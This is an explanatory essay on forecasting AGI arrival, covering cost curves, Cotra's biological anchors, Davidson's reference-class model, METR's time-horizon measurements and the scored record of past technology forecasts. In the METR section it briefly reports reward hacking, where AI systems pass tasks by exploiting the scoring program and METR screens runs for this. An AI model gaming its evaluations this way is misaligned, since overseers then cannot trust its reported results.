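Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name Moore's law more broadly, for the claim that the cost y of a technology falls exponentially with time t:

y = Be^(−μt)

Here B is the starting cost and μ is the rate of decline. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying the cost of aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on x, the total number of units made so far:

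y = Bx^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost always falls by the same fraction.

Under Moore's law costs fall with time regardless of production, whereas under Wright's law they fall as cumulative production grows. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because they give the same path when cumulative production grows exponentially. In that case w = μ/g, where w is the Wright's law exponent, μ is the rate at which costs fall and g is the rate at which cumulative production grows. The price of solar modules, for example, has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. When production was doubling about every three years, this equaled a fall of roughly a quarter per doubling.

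### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six laws for predicting technology costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Hindcasting is a useful check because a law with more adjustable numbers can fit past data more closely without predicting any better.

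| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total output so far | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Total output up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's output | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's output and earlier output | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and total output | Fitted the past well but predicted badly, so excluded from the ranking |

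The differences between the five ranked laws were small, about a tenth as large as the differences in how predictable the technologies were. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

Nagy and colleagues also measured how quickly forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. They found that the square root of the absolute value of log10(forecast cost / actual cost) started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 with each year ahead. A forecast ten years ahead is therefore typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one twenty years ahead by about 2.8.

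Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that each year's cost is last year's plus a steady change and a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the squared error at a horizon of h years grows in proportion to

h + h²/m.

Forecast error comes partly from shocks that accumulate after the forecast and partly from getting the trend slightly wrong, which adds more error each year. When the trend is estimated from only five past changes, the error from the trend becomes larger than the error from shocks after five years.

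Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on five past changes, and the errors grew with the horizon as their formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. They therefore allowed a fast year to make another fast year more likely, with a single number, θ, for the strength of this effect. They chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors, so the match is partly a result of that choice, although the same value had to fit all twenty horizons.

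### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt. They had 33 past yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.10 in the natural logarithm of the price and a standard deviation, K, of 0.15. The most likely price ten years later is easy to calculate:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $0.30.

The variance of the logarithm of the price is K²A/(1 + θ²), where

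A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m).

For m = 33 and h = 10, A is about 32.9, the variance is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The forecast for 2023 is $0.30. A 95 percent band extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the forecast by about 4.2, so the band runs from $0.07 to $1.26. The same formula gives about a 5 percent chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013, as Farmer and Lafond reported.

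We can now check the forecast for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for that year of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. This is about a quarter below the central forecast and well inside the band. But this is a weak test, because the band is so wide that it would also have contained an unchanged price.

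Forecasts from these laws sometimes overestimate progress and sometimes underestimate it. Farmer and Lafond found that progress at their longest horizons was slightly slower than predicted. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and models based on the two laws generally predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. A forecaster who adjusted every forecast to correct the bias found in one study would have made worse forecasts in the other.

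Baumgärtner and Farmer also show that the total cost of a technology can level off when one part of it stops getting cheaper. For solar power, module costs and the other costs of building a plant have both fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, but the other building costs haven't fallen. They therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power falls to about $8 by 2050. A curve fitted to the total cost of wind power would not show this floor until turbines had become a small part of the total.

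Their solar forecast also depends on which law continues to hold. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly when output grows more slowly, which raises the forecast for 2050 to between $12 and $15. Which figure is better can't be determined from past data, because output grew roughly exponentially in nearly every series that Nagy and colleagues studied.

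### Technologies with no price record

Wright's law starts from the cost of the first unit. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to fusion, with the first unit's cost as an input and a formula for how much cheaper later units become. Knowing the first unit's cost and the later reductions exactly would not be enough to predict when the first plant will open. For the same reason, even someone who had Wright's aeroplane data in 1890 could not have used it to predict when people would learn to fly.

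The records also leave out technologies that failed early. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if they had at least ten consecutive years of both cost and output data, which excludes anything that people tried to build and never sold. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Dropping them makes sense in a study of how improving technologies behave, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a new technology will improve.

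Farmer and Lafond found that their results stayed much the same when they removed half the technologies at random, so the results don't depend on a few unusual series. This check can't show whether adding the missing failed technologies would change the results, because every random half comes from the same list of survivors. The list is also a strange sample to compare with AGI, since 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are industrial chemicals and metals.

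Capability matters more than cost for AGI, and it also improves less smoothly. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to track the best electronic components on sale, measured by properties such as memory speed. They counted an advance whenever the best level improved by more than about 26 percent between observations. In the 29 capabilities they studied closely, 78 percent of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, on average 79 percent of the improvement came in the first year, compared with a third if progress had been steady.

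The 79 percent figure overstates the unevenness somewhat, because M'Hamdi and Jeong chose periods that began with a large gain. But they also tried to predict advances in a wider set of 204 capabilities. Forecasts that used information about competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale were no better than forecasts based only on the history of the best level reached. A steady fall in average cost therefore doesn't mean that anyone can predict when a particular capability will appear.

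### From computation to AGI

A forecaster can turn a cost curve into a date for AGI by assuming that AGI will arrive once developers can afford a certain amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She forecast transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the world, but people have often read her dates as dates for AGI.

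Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such a system from several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. Some started from the computation done by a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the system would have to learn to plan for. Another used all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 percent and left 10 percent for the possibility that they were all too low. She then projected how quickly developers would gain access to computation, and allowed for better algorithms that would reduce the amount needed.

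If effective computation grows by a factor of G each year, and AGI needs R times as much as the largest training run of 2020, the wait is

years = log R / log G.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. It reports that Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. The table shows how long it would take to close gaps of three sizes at each rate.

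| Computation needed, relative to 2020 | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million times | 13 | 7 |
| 1 trillion times | 22 | 12 |
| 100,000 trillion times | 31 | 17 |

Cotra's own central date was in the early 2050s, later than the 22 years in the table imply, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

A forecast like this can easily look more certain than it is if it reports only the uncertainty in prices. Suppose the price of computation behaves like the price of transistors, for which Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data. Their formula gives a 95 percent band at twenty years that extends a factor of about 35 each way. At 3.6-fold growth, an error of that size moves the date of AGI by less than three years. Moving up or down one row in the table moves the date by nine years, and nobody has the data to calculate a band for the computation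 AGI needs.

Past training runs can rule out low estimates of the computation needed for AGI, but not high ones. A common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which would be about 10^24 in its first thirty years. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used more than that to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which was not AGI. So 10^24 operations were not enough with the methods of the time.

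Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors have held up well. It says the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, would barely have changed the forecast. This shows that the average was not sensitive to the extreme anchors, but it doesn't show that the average was right. Astral Codex Ten judges the anchors partly by how far AI still seems to have to go, and concedes that their success may have been luck. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors from the start and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, which Astral Codex Ten says had not happened by 2026.

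The retrospective attributes most of the error to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 3. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, or about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be harder than progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

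Even the higher figure may not be final. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a rate of progress among the most efficient algorithms that is substantially above the central estimates in earlier work. A fixed compute requirement for AGI is of little use without an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, because better algorithms reduce the physical computation needed.

If the gap is a trillion-fold and the other inputs stay the same, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which he thought made the model overconfident. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects.

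## Measured progress in AI itself

Records of AI research are much more relevant to AGI than conjectures or solar panels, which a forecaster can use only by analogy. Some track research inputs, such as people and computation, and others track which tasks the resulting systems can do. Both inputs and capabilities have grown quickly, and forecasts based on them mostly give earlier dates than the older reference classes do. But nobody knows what level of either would amount to AGI.

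### Counting research effort instead of years

Davidson's basic model counts 1957 and 2019 as one trial each, although far more people worked on AI in 2019. To allow for this, he redefined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the work required. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts as the same number of trials as going from one million to two million.

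He justified the definition with an economic model of research by Charles Jones. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = δLA^φ

where δ is a constant and φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Researcher-years, R, accumulate at the rate L, so dA/dR = δA^φ. If φ is below 1, A eventually grows in proportion to R^(1/(1 − φ)), and every 1 percent increase in R raises A by the same percentage.

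This requires two assumptions. The first is that φ is below 1, which has some support because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. The second is that every 1 percent improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which Davidson admits is not a trivial claim.

He also needed a new first-trial probability. He converted his calendar-year figure of 1/300 instead of looking for data on how many researcher-years other ambitious technologies had taken. He assumed this figure suited a typical field growing by 4.3 percent a year, as American research did from 1930 to 2014. If AI research grows by 11 percent a year, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in that typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years and the next 16 as about 40,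 so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent.

For computation, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This requires a way to convert between computation and research. In OpenAI's image-recognition study, which Cotra also relied on, better algorithms cut the computation needed by half about 5.5 times over seven years. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years.

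He also had to guess how much computation developers would use in 2036. He assumed that its price would fall a hundredfold from 2020 and that the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Converting everything into years of a typical field reproduces his results to within a percentage point:

| What counts as a trial | Typical years, 1956–2020 | Typical years, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
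|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 1% more computation, $100 million run by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| 1% more computation, $100 billion run by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The two computation rows average about 10 percent. Davidson's central figure of 15 percent also includes three estimates based on biological comparisons like Cotra's. In two of those, the count starts long after 1956, so they include few failures.

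The new definitions are more relevant than calendar years, but the data behind them are weaker. None of Davidson's sources reported how quickly the number of AI researchers was growing, so he relied on the growth in published papers. His sources implied growth rates from 3 to 21 percent a year, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 3 to 11 percent. With an exchange rate of one or ten doublings instead of five, the 10 percent estimate becomes about 18 or 6 percent. By 2023, developers had also passed his lower spending figure for 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

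All these estimates except the biological comparisons still start from the 1/300 that Davidson drew from the older reference classes. Counting researchers and computation changes how quickly the trials go by, but adds no information about how hard AGI was to begin with.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates them. METR rates each system by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to finish as quickly as they could and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it used experts' estimates or times from its own quality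 checks.

The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the chance of success on a task of length t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long.

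A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. A system's chance of success varies between tasks of that length rather than being 50% on each. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

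Using human time as the scale avoids the saturation that limits most AI benchmarks. Once systems answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark can't measure further improvement, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. METR could draw a longer trend line because it combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the sets range from 66 tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

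*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the resulting horizons. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025 on an enlarged set of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

METR's first paper on the method, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks, with a doubling time of 196 days over the full series but only 89 days for models released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

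### Extrapolating from twelve hours

If the horizon is 12 hours now and doubles every D days, it reaches H hours after

D × log₂(H/12) days.

The table starts from February 2026 and counts 167 hours as a month of work and 2,000 hours as a year.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 89 days | If it doubles every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | 11 months (January 2027) | 26 months (April 2028) |
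| One work-year | 7.4 | 22 months (December 2027) | 50 months (April 2030) |
| Ten work-years | 10.7 | 31 months (September 2028) | 73 months (March 2032) |

The date depends about equally on the years used to fit the trend and on the horizon the forecaster thinks is enough. For a work-year horizon, fitting the trend from 2019 instead of 2024 adds 28 months. On the slower trend fitted from 2019, requiring a work-year instead of a work-month adds 24 months. If b is 1, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent takes two more doublings, which adds another 6 to 14 months.

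Choosing which years to include in the fit is another instance of Venn's problem. A fit that starts in 2019 includes more models than one that starts in 2024, but the early ones are less like today's systems. They could barely write a paragraph, and their developers trained them differently.

Recent results favour the faster rate, though not decisively. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest horizon at the time was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Within two months, Opus 4.6 was estimated to have a 12-hour horizon, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

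### How good the measurements are

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon is easy to estimate when a system completes the short tasks and fails the long ones, but Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's longest tasks, so the data set a minimum and hardly any maximum. Starting the extrapolation from 5.3 hours instead of 12 delays every date by 3 months at the faster rate or 8 at the slower one. Starting from 66 hours brings the dates forward by 7 or 17 months.

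METR had few tasks long enough to narrow the interval. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Even the work-month in the table is ten times that limit.

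With so few informative tasks left, the choice of statistical method matters more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

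An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR estimates.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1. It can't explain the later growth from o1's 40 minutes to 12 hours, which was all above the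 2-to-30-minute range and took about four doublings in 14 months, or roughly 100 days each.

Another source of error is reward hacking, in which AI systems sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it. METR uses language models and keywords to search for such runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose a system passes half its attempts at 12-hour tasks, and the reviewers reject a fifth of those passes. Its success rate on those tasks falls to 40 percent and, if b is 1, its horizon falls from 12 hours to 8.

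METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks postpone saturation, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so METR will probably have to estimate more of the human completion times.

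### What the tasks leave out

METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Each has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can score, and needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's existing code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, who might take much longer than someone who already knew the project. It also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

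In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time-horizon measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He points to differences from real work that METR's own paper lists: the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. These are fair objections to reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of anyone's job, but they are weaker objections to the trend, since a task set that is equally unrealistic every year can still show improvement.

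The November evaluations included some work that requires judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on code and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but work like this is harder to check. If progress depends on training with automatic checks, the trend on METR's original tasks will overstate progress on work that is harder to check.

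According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths implied by benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam inferred those lengths from the models' scores on a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from that inference.

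Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but this depends on the success rate used. We can fit a logistic curve to OpenAI's two results for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges). The 50 percent horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on just two points, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation shows how the same results can suggest either rapid progress or almost none.

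Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50 percent standard because he thinks unreliability is the main problem with current AI. This matters a good deal for forecasting AGI, because someone who succeeds only half the time can't do a job unless the work is easy to check.

The time horizon also doesn't measure breadth or cost, and Davidson's definition of AGI sets a standard for both. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in the slowest essential domain were a hundredth as long as software's and grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length 19 months after software's with a doubling time of 89 days, or 45 months after with a doubling time of 207 days. Nobody has shown that a horizon of a month, a year or ten years would amount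 to AGI. An AI system could plausibly reach a work-year on software and still fail at ordinary tasks, or become general well before then.

### Whether the trend should count for more

The case for giving this evidence the most weight is that it is recent and concerns AI itself. Davidson's model leaves it out, and adding it could change the result a lot. By the end of 2025, his calendar-year model gave a 2.9 percent chance of AGI by 2036. If recent progress was ten times as likely given AGI by 2036 as given no AGI by then, the odds rise tenfold and the chance becomes 23 percent. The factor of ten is only an example, but even an inexact measure of progress toward AGI could outweigh a starting estimate based on a few inventions.

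One objection to relying on measured AI progress is that the measurements are of something other than AGI, and more data can't remove that mismatch. Fusion researchers doubled their main measure of performance about every two years from the late 1960s to the 1990s and knew what level they needed, but they still have no power plant. AI researchers also have a steady trend, but they don't know what level AGI requires.

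The trend may also change. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported in November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess for that share as about 80 percent but notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Naam cites economists who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. If AI is speeding up its own development, even the 89-day doubling time may be too long for the next few years. If spending is responsible, progress could slow when companies can no longer keep increasing it.

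These objections mostly make the dates less certain but do little to support the much later dates that the older classes suggest. Suppose horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grow equally fast. Closing the gap then takes five more doublings, which moves the work-year horizon from December 2027 to March 2029 at the faster rate, or from April 2030 to February 2033 at the slower one. Someone who expects AGI to take another century must therefore argue that progress will slow sharply, or that AGI requires abilities that hardly improve as the horizon grows.

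## The record of past forecasts

The older reference classes suggest that AGI could take centuries, while trends in AI suggest that it could take years. The record of past technology forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust a new one. Researchers have scored more than a thousand of these forecasts, but few were for dates more than twenty years ahead. Forecasts of AGI are much more relevant, but nobody can score one until its date has passed or AGI has arrived.

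### How researchers score technology forecasts

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, led a forecast-scoring project for the US Department of Defense and reported on it in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to check, and found enough evidence to verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

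Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) described a smaller first round of the same work, with about 300 verified forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine forecast attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

Each forecast named a year and counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, in the first round, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. Since the rule allows more years of error at longer horizons, the longer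 forecasts must have missed by a larger fraction of their horizon, not just by more years.

A rate of 14 percent sounds terrible, but even a very good forecaster might not do much better. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, as the exponential curve for conjectures implies. A forecaster who knew that chance exactly and always named the median date would succeed whenever the event took between 0.7 and 1.3 times the median. The probability of that is

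2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3) ≈ 0.21.

Davidson's model with one virtual success spreads the possible dates more widely, and the probability falls to 1/1.7 − 1/2.3, or about 0.15. A low success rate can therefore mean that the forecasters were bad or that the events had no predictable schedule. If AGI has no predictable schedule, a single date for it will probably be wrong even if the probabilities behind it are reasonable.

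Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This gives some reason to trust AI researchers more when they say AGI is possible than when they give a date. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a forecaster can't improve a date by routinely moving it earlier or later.

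Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but this may be weak evidence that AGI forecasts will be accurate, because Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference and computing has unusually good trend data. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) pointed out that extrapolation had worked for other technologies but that there was no evidence it worked for AI. METR's time horizons have since provided a trend to extrapolate, but it covers only a few years.

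### Forecasts of twenty years or more

Fye and colleagues had so few forecasts beyond 20 years that they dropped them as outliers. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

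Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One, made in 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90. It is also usually impossible to tell whether the questions were hard, because nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that both Mullins and Fye et al. used for comparison.

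The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies avoid most of these problems, but they mainly cover shorter periods. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. His earlier study of political experts included questions up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, most of the forecasts he called long-term covered three to five years. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported that, on the longer-range questions, specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can apparently help over decades on some subjects, but these results don't show whether AI is one of them.

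Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of long forecasts, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects from population to space travel, and verified 435. She used the same 30 percent rule, except where a forecast gave its own range of dates.

| Method | Forecasts verified | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
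| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out 15 forecasts made by combining methods or analysing other sources. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so their poor results at long range may not hold for expert opinion in general. The qualitative trends all came from one NASA report. Among the quantitative forecasts, 19 of the 28 in a NASA document were right, compared with 2 of the 10 in a United Nations report on agriculture. The comparison between methods is therefore largely a comparison between a few documents on different subjects.

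The longest forecasts did no worse than the others, with success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the long forecasts in the first defence study. Part of the difference may be because Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins also could not verify 43 percent of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and we don't know whether those did equally well.

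Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure for military technology. They collected 81 statements about what would exist by 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate them from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average rating was 0.76. But a forecast could count as a success however early the technology arrived, so the ratings measured whether the forecasters named feasible technologies more than whether they got the timing right. The same standard would count a forecast of AGI by 2100 as correct if AGI arrived in 2030.

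### Predictions of AGI itself

Until AGI arrives, every scored prediction of its date will be a failure. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and we can score him as wrong. A prediction of 2040 may turn out to be exactly right, but we can't score it yet. The poor record of past predictions is therefore partly a result of censoring.

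In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and that current predictions resembled ones that had already failed. These similarities suggested that experts had little special knowledge of the date.

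AI Impacts later found that Armstrong and Sotala had based their comparison of experts and non-experts on a misread spreadsheet column. They had taken a record of how people reached their predictions for a record of who was an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Those working on AGI may know more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

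The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column. People can keep saying that AGI is twenty years away without contradicting themselves if they think it has the same chance of arriving every year, because the expected wait then never shortens. But a median wait of twenty years gives only a one in eight chance of going sixty years without AGI. Someone who accepted that wait in the 1960s should have lengthened it by now, unless they had other evidence that AGI was getting closer.

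### Scored forecasts of AI milestones

Forecasts of narrower achievements in AI are the nearest scorable substitute for forecasts of AGI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. They expected the best system to solve 12.7 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3 percent. Systems also improved faster than the forecasters expected on a broad test of academic knowledge, but less than expected at recognising images altered to fool them.

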